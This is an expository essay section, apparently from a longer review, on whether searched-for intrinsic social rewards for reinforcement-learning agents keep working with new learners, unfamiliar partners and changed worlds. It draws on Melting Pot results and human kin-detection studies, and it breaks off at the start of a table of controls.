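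Some drives depend on the learner much less. In another experiment, a Q-learning agent had to swing the tip of a two-jointed arm above a line. Sorg and colleagues varied how finely the agent divided the arm's angles and speeds, which changes what it can learn. The best drive, a reward for the height of the tip minus 0.1, was nearly the same at every setting and helped at all but the coarsest.

At the other extreme, changing only the learner's lifespan can reverse the best drive. In Sorg's example, an agent can eat worms, worth 0.04 points of fitness each, or carry a worm to a pond and eat a fish, worth 1 point. Learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps. The best drive strongly rewards eating fish and penalizes eating worms if the agent lives for at least 26,000 steps. For lifespans between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best drive does the opposite, because the agent would have too little time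 left to benefit from learning to fish.

Those figures are for an agent that acts at random 10% of the time. An agent that acts at random more often is more likely to eat the worm by accident on the way to the pond, so it needs a longer life before fishing is worth learning. For some lifespans, then, two agents that differ only in how often they act at random need drives of opposite sign in the same world, and a drive moved from one to the other would fail.

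Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, also count the computing time needed to find a good reward. In a foraging world much like the bird's, they asked whether an agent with little computing time should use all of it to plan, or plan less deeply and use the rest to improve its reward. Improving the reward worked better when the agent had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, deeper planning with the plain reward worked better, and a planner that looked 11 steps ahead behaved optimally.

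Their agents' rewards are not drives, because they change during the agents' lives, but the result matters for drives too. Bratman and colleagues mention that a search that takes a lot of computation may still be worthwhile if the reward stays in use for long enough. A drive that suits only one learner doesn't stay useful for long, because someone has to repeat the search whenever the learner improves. The drive may also help less after each improvement.

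### A reward learned over whole lifetimes

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) reports the most thorough test across learners. Its drive is a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step. The network takes in the agent's history since the start of its life, including extrinsic rewards and the ends of episodes, and produces one number at each step. The agent learns from this number alone.

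The search judges the network by the *lifetime return*, which is the extrinsic reward the agent collects over its whole life:

lifetime return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … until the end of life

Random ABC, one of their worlds, is a 5 × 5 room with three objects. An episode ends when the agent reaches an object or after 10 steps, and a life lasts 50 episodes. At the start of each life, object A gets a random value between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. These values stay fixed throughout the life.

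An agent that always goes to C earns 0.25 per episode on average, or 12.5 in a lifetime if later rewards count in full. An agent that tries A and C once each, then sticks with the better one, earns about 0.40 per episode from then on and about 19 in total. The first trip to A earns nothing on average and can lose a whole point. If each episode were scored separately, a bad first trip would count only as a loss, while the lifetime return also includes what the agent gains from it later.

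Zheng and colleagues improved the reward network by gradient ascent:

1. Start an agent with a random policy in a room with newly drawn values.
2. Let it update its policy a few times using the network's rewards.
3. Calculate how a small change in each of the network's weights would have altered those updates, and whether the altered policy would have made successful actions more likely.
4. Adjust the weights accordingly and continue the agent's life. When it ends, start again with a new agent.

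The calculation in the third step is called a *meta-gradient*, because it takes a gradient through the agent's own learning. With η for the weights of the reward network and θ for those of the policy, it is:

gradient for η = average of [lifetime return × ∇θ log π(a|s) × ∇η θ]

The last factor measures how the reward network affects the policy's weights, and the middle one measures how those weights affect the probability of the action taken. Their product, scaled by the lifetime return, gives the direction in which to change the reward. A life can contain thousands of policy updates, too many to trace back through, so Zheng and colleagues stopped after five and used a second network to estimate the return from the rest of the life.

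With the resulting drive, new agents explored nearly optimally. In one life where A was worth 0.2 and C was worth 0.1, the drive rewarded the agent for going to A in the first episode, to C in the second, and back to A in the third. If the agent had visited C first, the drive led it to A next. It discouraged visits to B throughout. Versions of the network that received only the current step as input did much worse, because that input didn't show which objects the agent had already tried.

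### New actions and a new algorithm

Zheng and colleagues then trained new agents on the finished drive in Random ABC, with three changes to the learner:

- They reversed the actions, so that "left" moved the agent right and "up" moved it down.
- They added four diagonal moves to the original four.
- They replaced the learning algorithm. The search had used *actor-critic* agents, which adjust the probabilities of their actions directly with the help of a learned estimate of future reward. The new agents used Q-learning.

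The drive helped the new agents in all three cases. Zheng and colleagues give the results as learning curves without numerical values, so there is no exact transfer score to compare with others.

They say the drive works with new actions because it rewards changes in the agent's state. A step towards A earns the same reward whichever action produced it. Their formal definition also includes the actions in the history, so the network may have had to learn to ignore them. A reward tied to particular actions, like the river's drive B, could fail with a new agent even in the same world, because that agent might clean the river in some other way.

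The three tests differ in difficulty. A new agent starts with a random policy, so swapping left and right makes the room no harder or easier to learn, and a drive that ignores the actions is bound to pass. The diagonal moves change more, because they cut the longest walk across the room from eight steps to four, and an agent may learn a shorter walk sooner. Changing the algorithm is the strongest test, because the search adjusted the drive by following its effects through actor-critic updates, and Q-learning uses rewards differently.

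Even so, the tests are narrow. Every transplant used the same small room, objects and ranges of values, and only one new algorithm was tested. Zheng and colleagues also trained a drive in a version where A and C exchange values every 250 episodes, but they did not move it to another learner. That drive began to penalize the agent's favourite object a few episodes before each exchange, which made the agent's behaviour more random and helped it adapt. The right time to start the penalty presumably depends on how fast the agent changes its policy, so a faster learner might abandon a good object too early and a slower one might not react in time.

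They compared their drive with two ways of transferring a policy. *RL²* trains a recurrent policy over many lives. In a new life the policy's weights stay fixed, and it adapts using its memory of what has happened. *MAML* finds a starting policy that can adapt to a new task with a few updates.

With the original actions, RL² did better than the drive because its agents could already walk to an object in their first episode, while agents with the drive had to learn to walk from scratch. In the end, agents with the drive did about as well as RL² and better than MAML. With reversed actions, RL² and MAML did badly because their policies kept producing movements that suited the old actions. Neither policy could be used with the extra actions or with Q-learning.

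A drive passes on knowledge slowly, so someone who plans to keep the same learner may do better to transfer the policy. Zheng and colleagues don't claim that rewards are the better choice in general.

### Later tests with other learners

*Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) reports transplants of reward networks, an approach that goes back to *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The search used one learning algorithm, such as Q-learning, and the test used another, such as its close relative SARSA. The new agents learned efficiently. But in two of the tasks, walking along a cliff and balancing a pole on a cart, agents trained with some of the networks learned a good policy and then got worse, so a test that stopped early would have counted those transfers as successes.

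Varying the learner during the search may help, much as varying the home world does. The 2022 work also trained whole artificial environments for agents to practise in, and the worst results came from environments trained with a learner whose settings never changed. The reward networks worked with a range of settings, such as different learning rates and discount factors. A search for social drives could try each candidate in several kinds of learner.

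Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, searched for rewards that help an agent copy an expert. In this kind of training, a network called the *discriminator* learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's. Its output, x, is positive for actions that the expert takes more often than the agent in a given situation, and negative for actions that the agent takes more often. A fixed formula then turns x into a reward. People had derived several such formulas from theory, and Chirra and colleagues had a language model combine and revise them. They tested 200 candidates on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders, and kept the ones whose agents ended up most like the expert. The winner was:

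reward = 0.5 × sigmoid(x) × (tanh(x) + 1)

This formula's output rises in an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. It is 0.25 at x = 0, where the agent and the expert behave alike, and only 0.002 at x = −2, which is typical of random behaviour. GAIL, the best of the older formulas in this game, gives 0.69 and 0.13 at the same points, so it still rewards behaviour that is close to random. Chirra and colleagues think this makes learning with GAIL less stable.

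The search had used PPO agents. When Chirra and colleagues trained new agents in the same game with another algorithm, A2C, the new formula still clearly beat GAIL. Switching from PPO to A2C is a smaller change than switching from an actor-critic method to Q-learning, because PPO and A2C are both actor-critic methods. Their tests in other games kept PPO, so they don't show whether the formula would still work if both the game and the algorithm changed.

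### Drives that read the learner's own estimates

Some drives take their input from the learner. Sorg and colleagues' penalty uses the errors of the agent's model, and one version of Wang and colleagues' reward network uses the players' estimates of their own future rewards. Changing the learner changes the input to such a drive, even if the world stays the same.

One problem is that the size of a learner's estimated future reward depends on its discount factor. Suppose a group steadily eats one apple every two steps. The estimate is 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 with a discount factor of 0.9, but 50 with a discount factor of 0.99. The invented drive for Harvest, which rewards moderate eating and penalizes excess, would give 6 for an input of 5 and −39 for an input of 50. If the drive took these estimates as input, the learner with the higher discount factor would get a large penalty for the same moderate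 harvest.

The formula found by Chirra and colleagues also depends on a learned estimate, since its only input is the discriminator's output. They tested it with several ways of *regularizing* the discriminator (keeping it from fitting its data too closely). The table gives average scores over three games, where 0 is random play and 1 is the expert's level.

| Regularization of the discriminator | New formula | GAIL |
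|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty (used in the search) | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Spectral normalization | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The new formula won with two of the four methods that the search had not used and lost with the other two. The games, the experts and the formula were the same throughout, so changing how the discriminator learned was enough to remove the formula's advantage.

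A social drive may depend on the learner even more, because it may have to respond to things that no sense organ detects, such as another's disappointment. Steven Byrnes's essay series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) discusses how human brains might do this. In this account, inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem produce rewards and basic reactions, while the cortex starts with almost no knowledge and learns a model of the world. Genes can connect an inborn circuit to the taste of sugar, because the nerves for taste follow the same plan in everyone, but not directly to the idea of a friend's disappointment, because each brain forms its own pattern of activity for that idea.

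Byrnes suggests that the brain has to learn the connection, with some inborn help. Simple inborn detectors respond to things like faces and voices. Other circuits learn to predict these responses from cortical activity, so that eventually the thought of a person can set off a response that at first required seeing or hearing one. Thinking about someone else's pain may also briefly activate patterns the brain learned from one's own pain. The inborn circuits would then receive a weak pain signal together with a sign that the thought concerns another person, and could respond with something like compassion. This is a hypothesis, and many of its details are uncertain.

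If Byrnes's account is roughly right, an inborn social drive is only part of a mechanism, and the learner has to supply the rest. A Q-learning agent whose table records only its own position does not represent companions, so this kind of drive would not work in it. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by giving their reward networks every player's true reward. Mohamed and colleagues' agents, which estimate how others are doing using a prediction learned from their own rewards, are closer to what Byrnes describes.

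If such a prediction is wrong, a general drive can behave like a fitted one. Drive C from the river example rewards the cleaner when its companion benefits and penalizes it when the companion is harmed. If the cleaner has to judge this for itself and has only ever eaten good apples, it will count every apple its companion eats on contaminated soil as a benefit. Drive C then gives the same rewards as drive A, and the cleaner keeps feeding its companion harmful apples even though the drive rewards the right thing.

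A social drive's failure in a new learner is therefore weak evidence that the drive was never about others. If the world has changed too, the experimenter should first test the new learner with the drive in the home world. If the new learner does well on extrinsic reward alone, the drive may only have made up for a weakness in the old learner. If it does badly, the experimenter can replace its estimates of how its companions are doing with their true rewards, on the same scale as the estimates the drive used at home. If the drive then works, the problem was the new learner's estimates.

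## Moving the drive to unfamiliar partners

A drive that works in a new world and with a new learner may still depend on the agent's partners. Each agent is part of the other agents' environment, so new partners can change what an action leads to even if the map, the rules and the learning algorithm stay the same. Wang and colleagues couldn't rule out this dependence, because the five players in their search always shared one reward network.

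*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) treats cooperation with unfamiliar partners as a separate challenge. Strangers who want the same outcome only have to coordinate. When their interests conflict, an agent also has to work out who will cooperate in return and avoid being exploited by those who won't.

### Conventions

A small game in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) shows how familiar partners can hide an agent's weakness. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid that has two green squares, one up and one down. At every step, each agent loses 1 point, but both gain 3 if they are standing on different green squares. Agents that train together settle on a convention, such as the left agent going up and the right agent going down. Another pair may settle on the reverse.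 Either convention works perfectly within its own pair, but agents from different pairs may head for the same square.

A drive could come to encode such a convention. One drive might reward the left agent for reaching the upper square and the right agent for reaching the lower one, while another might reward each agent for standing on the square its partner has left free. If both agents have the same drive, either drive can produce a perfect score. But if the left agent is paired with a partner that always goes up, the convention drive sends the left agent up too, and neither agent gains anything. With the other drive, a new agent can learn to go down. The convention drive rewarded only positions on the map, and it seemed to be about the partner because the partner had the same drive.

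### Retraining agents or placing them

An experimenter can train new agents from scratch on the frozen drive among the new partners, or place already trained agents among them. Only training new agents tests the drive alone, because trained agents bring their old conventions and may fail even if the drive is general. Almost all the evidence on unfamiliar partners comes from placing trained agents.

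Retraining also requires the experimenter to decide whether the new partners have fixed policies or keep learning. Partners that keep learning may adjust to the newcomer, for instance by giving up cleaning once another agent does it. The experimenter also has to decide whether to give the drive to one agent or several, and this can determine the result.

### A drive that helps a pair and hurts its owner

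Suppose an agent and its partner can each keep what they have or give up 1 point so that the other gains 3. Their scores are as follows, with the agent's first.

| | Partner gives | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Agent keeps | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player that learns only from its own points will keep, because giving lowers its score by 1 point whatever its partner does. Two such players both end up with 0. If a drive instead rewards a player with its own points plus half of its partner's, giving changes the reward by −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, so the player gives, again whatever its partner does.

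| Who receives the drive | Agent's points | Partner's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players, when neither had it | 0 → 2 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 4 |
| The agent, when the partner is selfish | 0 → −1 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 2 |
| The agent, when the partner already has it | 3 → 2 | −1 → 2 | 2 → 4 |

The drive helps its owner only in the first row, where the partner receives it too. Otherwise the agent loses 1 point by having it, even if the partner is generous. A selfish partner exploits the agent, and further learning won't correct this because, with the drive, the agent gets −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 for giving and nothing for keeping.

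Whether the drive has transferred to the selfish partner depends on whose points count. If the pair's total counts, the drive has transferred completely. An agent rewarded with that total would also give, so the transfer score with that reward as the reference is (2 − 0) / (2 − 0) = 1. If only the agent's own points count, the drive has failed to transfer. The transfer score is then undefined, because no reward could bring the agent more than 0 points from a partner that always keeps, and the experimenter would have to report the loss of 1 point instead. If only the partner's points count, the drive does as well as any drive could.

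A gift can also raise the partner's points while lowering the pair's total. A drive that counted the partner's points double would make the agent give even if it lost 4 points per gift and the partner still gained only 3. Each gift would then lower the total by 1.

Kong and colleagues ran an experiment much like the one in the second row. In a small version of Cleanup for four players, they trained one agent on the group's total reward alongside three selfish learners. Four selfish learners earn almost nothing in this game. The agent trained on the total did all the cleaning and earned nothing itself, but the group's reward rose about as high as it did with one of Kong and colleagues' own gift-giving agents. A test would have to measure the group's total reward, rather than the agent's own score, to detect this large benefit.

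A drive can guard against exploitation by treating partners differently. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) describes a hand-designed reward that adds another agent's reward in proportion to the genes the two share. In its example, this reward removes the conflict in a prisoner's dilemma between two players that match in three genes out of four. In the giving game, an agent with this reward would weight such a partner's points by 0.75 and gain −1 + 0.75 × 3 = 1.25 by giving. With a partner that matched in only one gene, it would lose 0.25 by giving, so it would keep.

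Among strangers, then, this drive makes its owner selfish. If the experimenter measures the group's total, this selfishness will look like a failure to transfer, even though the drive still rewards the success of kin, as it did at home.

The experimenter therefore has to choose the measure before seeing any results, because one of the three will often look favourable. The natural choice is the fitness measure that the search used. Wang and colleagues selected their shared networks on the group's total, so judging one of those networks by its owner's score would test it on something it wasn't selected for. Reporting the other two scores as well would show who did worse as a result of any gain.

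### Melting Pot

The best-developed method for testing agents with strangers is Melting Pot, which Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. It separates the physical game, called the *substrate*, from the agents in it. Researchers can train their agents in the substrate without limit, then test these *focal* agents among a *background population* of bots they have never encountered. Neither the focal agents nor the bots learn during the test. A substrate paired with a background population is called a *scenario*.

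In *resident* scenarios, the focal agents are the majority and have to cope with a few unfamiliar bots. In *visitor* scenarios, they are the minority and may have to fit in with the bots' habits. *Universalization* scenarios fill every place with copies of a single focal agent, with no bots, to find out what happens if everyone behaves the same way.

Leibo and colleagues made many of the bots by training them on special rewards. For some bots, they trained several simple behaviours and joined them with a short script. One such bot cleans the river in Clean Up only while others are cleaning.

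The main score is the average return of the focal agents and excludes the bots' points. Leibo and colleagues wanted a score they could use in every game, and the total of all players' points is always zero in a purely competitive one. They suggest measuring the bots' return separately, as a sign of how the agents might affect people.

They compared selfish agents, each trained on its own reward, with *prosocial* agents, each trained on the group's average reward. This shared reward is a simple hand-designed drive. The table gives points per focal agent for V-MPO, the learning algorithm that did best on average.

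| Game and companions | Selfish | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest, 16 familiar agents | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| Commons Harvest, 14 focal agents and 2 greedy bots | 16.2 | 24.5 |
| Commons Harvest, 10 focal agents and 6 greedy bots | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| Clean Up, 7 familiar agents | 0.0 | 188.6 |
| Clean Up, 3 focal agents and 4 bots that clean | 280.5 | 354.5 |
| Clean Up, 4 focal agents and 3 bots that never clean | 0.0 | 28.4 |
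| Clean Up, 7 copies of one agent | 0.9 | 13.5 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 8 familiar agents | 7.3 | 18.6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 1 focal agent and 7 cooperating bots | 21.3 | 6.0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 6 focal agents and 2 defecting bots | 7.0 | 6.2 |

In the open version of Commons Harvest, selfish agents earned about 16 points regardless of their partners. Prosocial agents earned four times as much among themselves, but they lost most of that advantage when playing with two greedy bots and earned less than the selfish agents when playing with six. Agents trained with A3C, an older algorithm, followed the same pattern. The prosocial ones earned 51.2 points among themselves, 16.4 with two bots and 5.5 with six, while the selfish ones stayed between 16 and 17.

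Prosocial agents did better in Clean Up. With V-MPO, they beat the selfish agents in every row. But with a third algorithm, OPRE, selfish agents did better than prosocial ones when they visited bots that cleaned all or half of the time. The selfish V-MPO agents also went from 0 points to 280.5 just by joining bots that did the cleaning, so a high score with new partners may be mostly due to what the partners do.

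Leibo and colleagues attribute some of the prosocial agents' poor results to their training. The agents had never met a defector, so they had learned only to cooperate, and defectors could exploit them. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, prosocial agents also did much worse among seven cooperating bots than among themselves, which exploitation probably doesn't explain. Perhaps they had come to rely on familiar companions to start the exchanges that earn points.

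The copies in Clean Up show most clearly how much a group's score depends on its trained policies. All the prosocial agents had learned from the same kind of reward, in the same game and with the same algorithm. They earned 188.6 points each when they played together, but copies of one agent earned only 13.5. The population had probably divided the work between cleaners and eaters, and a group of only cleaners or only eaters earns little.

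So these results don't show that the shared reward fails among strangers. In Commons Harvest, an agent can protect the apples by zapping a greedy bot whenever the bot gets too close to a patch. New agents trained on the shared reward among such bots would have a reason to learn this, since it would save apples for the group. The agents in the test had trained only with one another and may never have needed to learn it.

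The verdict also depends on whose returns are scored. A selfish visitor to the cooperating bots earned 21.3 points by exploiting them, which counts as good play in Melting Pot. When Leibo and colleagues measured the bots' returns instead, leaving out purely competitive games and resident scenarios, the bots did better on average with prosocial visitors. The main exceptions were games about chemistry and cooking, in which the prosocial agents had never learned to do their share of the work.

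### Newer results with strangers

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets et al., 2022) expanded the suite from 21 substrates to more than 50 and from about 85 scenarios to more than 250. Prosocial agents again did worse overall, but they did best in several games, including Clean Up, the open version of Commons Harvest and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Prisoner's Dilemma result is surprising because in 2021 the selfish V-MPO agents had won five of the game's six scenarios that included bots. By 2022, Agapiou and colleagues had retuned the algorithms and added a two-player version of the game, so the change has no single obvious cause. A ranking of drives could be just as sensitive to the choice of partners.

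They also found a cooking scenario in which agents that acted at random scored higher than any of the trained agents. The random agents stayed out of the way of the competent bots, while the trained ones got in their way.

An average over many kinds of partner can hide what a high score depends on. A contest based on Melting Pot tested agents from 23 teams in 51 scenarios they had not seen. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimated the abilities behind the results. They found that the top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that required no cooperation, and that some lower-ranked entries had stronger cooperative abilities. The winner had used hard-coded behaviour tailored to particular games. A drive tested among many partner populations could also do well on average while helping only where cooperation doesn't matter, so separate results for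 each kind of partner are more informative.

More recent tests also use unfamiliar partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a contest in which language-model agents entered unfamiliar situations with no information about the other players' strategies. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), agents that predict their partner's intention outperformed the other methods compared, both with 12 partners in a cooking game and with three Melting Pot bots in a mining game. None of this work freezes a reward and trains new agents on it among unfamiliar partners.

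### Varied worlds and varied partners

A search for drives that work with unfamiliar partners needs variety in either the partners or the environments. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, measured the effects of each separately, though for policies rather than drives. They used four games: a six-player version of Harvest, an eight-player traffic game, the two-player cooking game Overcooked, and two-on-two Capture the Flag.

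McKee and colleagues varied the environment by training agents on between 1 and 10,000 levels of each game, then testing them on 100 new levels. In all four games, agents trained on more levels did better on the new ones. With about 1,000 training levels, the gap in performance between familiar and new levels was close to zero.

To vary the partners, the researchers trained agents on a single level in populations of 1, 2, 4 or 8, and also 16 in Capture the Flag. In larger populations, two agents picked at random were more likely to act differently in the same situation. This variety helped in Overcooked and in Capture the Flag, where the agents' skill rating rose from 751 in a population of one to 1,145 in a population of 16. It made no detectable difference in the traffic game or in Harvest. The Harvest result is the most relevant to social drives because Harvest is the only social dilemma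 of the four. However, with only five training runs per population size, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

The Harvest agents' scores also depended on their companions' training. Agents trained on one level that joined five companions trained on 10,000 levels scored highest. Agents with the opposite combination scored lowest. An experimenter who compared the agents' individual scores could easily mistake a difference between their companions for a difference between the agents themselves.

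In another Harvest experiment, McKee and colleagues gave agents an intrinsic reward for keeping the group's rewards close to a target distribution. The agents' behaviour varied significantly more when their targets differed, but when they all had the same target, it varied no more than that of agents without this reward. Even a large partner population may therefore be a narrow test if every partner has the same drive.

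Jha and colleagues asked whether varied worlds could prepare agents for new partners. Their agents trained only with copies of themselves, but the world changed in every episode. In the game with two green squares, they moved the squares and the starting positions during training, and reserved the original arrangement for the test. With new partners, the agents scored 0.931, where a player that always responded perfectly would score 0.955. Agents trained on the original arrangement did worse, even if they had practised with a variety of partners. A likely reason is that a rule like "left goes up" is of little use when the squares move between episodes, so the agents had to pay attention to each other.

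Jha and colleagues found much the same in Overcooked, using a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. Agents trained in a single kitchen scored zero with new partners in 100 new kitchens, even when their training was designed to prepare them for varied partners. Agents trained in many kitchens still cooperated.

They then had 80 people play with the agents in two kitchens. The agents trained in many kitchens had never seen either one. They scored higher than agents that had practised in those two kitchens with a population of varied partners, but lower than the best specialised method, which had also trained there. Yet people found the agents trained in many kitchens more adaptable and less frustrating than the specialists, and bumped into them less often. As in the giving game, the ranking depended on whether agents were judged by score or by their partner's experience.

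A search over varied worlds might eliminate convention drives in the same way, because a reward for going to the upper square stops working when the squares move. It would help less against exploitation, because if all the players in the search share a generous drive, each meets only generous partners on every map, and selection never penalizes the drive for being defenceless against selfish ones. Overcooked couldn't have revealed this problem either, since both players receive the same reward for every dish.

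### The transplant that nobody has reported

No study appears to have frozen a social reward found by search and trained new agents on it in a new partner population. The experiment by Kong and colleagues comes close. Their agent learned from a fixed reward among selfish partners, but that reward was the group's total reward and did not come from a search.

Melting Pot already provides most of what such a test would need. To estimate how well an agent could do in each scenario, Leibo and colleagues trained agents called *exploiters* among the bots to maximize their own returns. In a transplant, the exploiters could serve as the baseline for other new agents trained among the same bots on the frozen drive. Training in the test scenarios would invalidate a contest between policies, but it is acceptable here as long as the drive did not evolve among those bots.

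The Clean Up scenario with three bots that never clean would be a good place to start. The exploiters earned nothing there, even though they had trained in that scenario, while the prosocial V-MPO agents averaged 28.4 points without any practice against the bots. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters that share rewards among themselves might do better in such games, and such agents could provide the reference. This version of Clean Up has seven players, so an experimenter would first have to build a five-player version with its own bots to test the 2019 reward networks unaltered.

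## What a pass or a failure shows

Suppose somebody runs the missing experiment, and a transplanted drive helps new agents among strangers. The natural conclusion is that the drive is general. If it had not helped, the natural conclusion would be that it was fitted. Both conclusions rest on four premises:

1. A general drive keeps its benefit after a transplant.
2. A fitted drive loses its benefit.
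3. The target world changes the peculiarities of the home world and keeps the social relation.
4. The transfer score reflects the drive, and not tuning or chance.

Any of these can be false, which affects how much a result shows. In an invented example, 100 general drives and 100 fitted ones take the test, and 70 of the general drives and 30 of the fitted ones pass. A drive that passes then has a 70% chance of being general, and one that fails has a 30% chance. If better controls let only 5 fitted drives pass, a pass becomes strong evidence, at 70/75 or 93%. A drive that fails still has a 30/125 or 24% chance of being general, because so many general drives fail too. An experimenter therefore needs different precautions to trust a pass than to trust a failure.

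### Why a general drive may fail

A drive may fail in the target environment because that environment calls for a different social preference. The networks that evolved in Cleanup and Harvest had different weights. If this reflects a real difference between the games, the Cleanup drive could do badly in Harvest even though it rewards other players' success. That failure would show that Harvest calls for a different social preference, not that the drive exploited a quirk of Cleanup. A drive may also fail because the new learner is too limited to benefit from it, or because the new learner lacks the weakness that the drive made up for.

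A general drive can also fail the test because of its cues. Animals often can't observe what matters for their fitness, so their drives respond to cues that usually accompany it. Humans may recognise their siblings this way, and something like a transplant to a new environment has occurred in human history.

Helping a sibling can spread one's own genes, since siblings share them, while the children of close relatives tend to be less healthy. But people can't see relatedness. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, propose that the brain estimates it for each familiar person, and that a high estimate increases generosity and reduces sexual interest. They point out that a child couldn't learn from scratch which cues mark a sibling, because it would already have to know who its siblings were. Evolution must therefore have built in cues that were reliable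 among our ancestors. One is seeing one's own mother care for a newborn. Younger siblings can't use this cue to identify older ones, because they weren't alive when the older ones were born. They need another cue, the number of years that two children live together.

Surveys of more than 600 people fitted this account. In one sample of 154 students, Lieberman and colleagues measured altruism by counting the favours a student had done for a sibling in the past month and asking how willing the student would be to donate a kidney to that sibling. Altruism rose with the years spent together when the cue from the mother was missing (a correlation of 0.41), but was high and almost unrelated to those years when the cue was present (0.05). Disgust at the thought of sex with the sibling followed a similar pattern. Years together did not predict how generous the students were in general.

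The cue seemed to work even between people who knew they were not related. Among students with an older step- or adoptive sibling, more years together still went with more altruism (0.38) and, among men, with more disgust (0.47), but these figures come from only 22 and 16 pairs respectively. For older siblings in general, students' beliefs about kinship predicted altruism better than years together did, controlling for each (0.29 against 0.12). All of these findings are correlational and based on self-reports.

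### Unrelated children who grew up together

Unrelated children who grow up in the same home provide a stronger test because the cue is present without kinship. In *Incest Avoidance and the Incest Taboos*, Wolf treats two such cases as natural experiments.

The first is from Taiwan, where some families adopted a young girl and raised her with the son she would later marry. In *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion* (2009), Shor and Simchai, who are critics of the theory, summarise Wolf's figures for more than 14,000 marriages. Couples who first met on their wedding day had 25% more children than couples who had grown up together, who were 2.5 times as likely to divorce. The younger the girl had been at adoption, the worse these marriages tended to do.

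The second case is the Israeli kibbutz, a collective farming community where children of the same age used to live together in a children's house. In 1971 Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people from kibbutzim. His abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Incest Avoidance*, reports no marriages within a peer group. Later accounts of the same data count 14 such marriages, but none of these couples had spent all of their first six years together.

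Critics explain both cases differently. Many of the adopted girls in Taiwan were treated harshly, and such marriages had low status. The couples still had more than four children on average, so growing up together had at most weakened their desire. In the kibbutzim, many parents and teachers discouraged romance within the peer group. *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* (Shor, 2015) also cites a reanalysis by John Hartung, who found about as many marriages within peer groups as one would expect given the other partners available.

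Shor and Simchai interviewed 60 people who had grown up in kibbutzim. More than half remembered being attracted to at least one member of their group, and only two reported aversion. The interviews relied on memory and did not compare these feelings with attraction to people outside the group. In a survey of 49 people by Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel, men were less attracted to women they had lived with for longer, but women were more attracted to men they had lived with for longer. The same people judged sex between a brother and sister to be far more wrong than sex between classmates, although kibbutz children spent more time with their classmates than with their siblings.

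Surveys about real siblings also give mixed results. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, asked Chinese students about a story in which a brother and sister have sex. Disapproval was stronger among students with a sibling within three years of their own age, but only for men who lacked the cue from the mother. In *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, years spent with a sibling of the other sex did not have the expected effect.

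The kibbutz evidence for sexual aversion is weak. The Taiwanese evidence is better, because the families there wanted the marriages to work. Even Shor accepts that growing up together may reduce attraction without any taboo, though perhaps only because people get used to each other.

If the effect is real, this drive failed to transfer. Couples who had grown up together had 20% fewer children than other couples (1/1.25 = 0.8). The drive is general relative to worlds where children grow up with their siblings, but fitted relative to worlds where families raise unrelated children together, although it concerns other people in both. An artificial drive could fail in the same way if it relied on time spent together as a cue for kinship. An experimenter could test for this by replacing the cue with true relatedness and checking whether the drive's benefit returned.

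### Why a fitted drive may pass

A drive fitted to one world will pass if the target world shares the peculiarity it depends on. In the invented river example, drive B, which rewards the act of cleaning, would pass on a hundred new maps as long as the soil was alive on all of them.

A drive may also help only because it makes reward more frequent. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents for influencing one another's actions, and they cite as an advantage that this reward is "richer and less sparse". Where apples are rare, almost any reward that keeps agents moving and exploring may help them find some.

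A bad drive can also pass if fitness is measured by the group's total reward. Jaques and colleagues found that groups in Harvest sometimes earned a very high total because one agent had failed to learn and never collected any apples. With one fewer player stripping the patches, the others could harvest sustainably. A drive that stopped one player in five from collecting apples might therefore be mistaken for a drive for restraint.

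Jaques and colleagues excluded such runs. As another check, they multiplied the group's total by 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone earns the same. Suppose five players earn 200 points each in one group, while in another group four players earn 300 each and one earns nothing. The first group has a Gini coefficient of 0, so its score stays at its total of 1,000. The second group has a higher total, 1,200, but its Gini coefficient is 0.2, so its score is 1,200 × 0.8 = 960.

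### Controls

Before transplanting a drive, an experimenter can check whether the social relation exists in the target world. Hughes and colleagues' comparison of cooperators and defectors could show whether the event the drive rewards still helps the other players. It is harder to know whether the target world has removed the right peculiarities of the original, because nobody knows in advance which ones the drive depends on. The following controls can narrow this down.

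| Control | Explanation that it can exclude |
|---|---|
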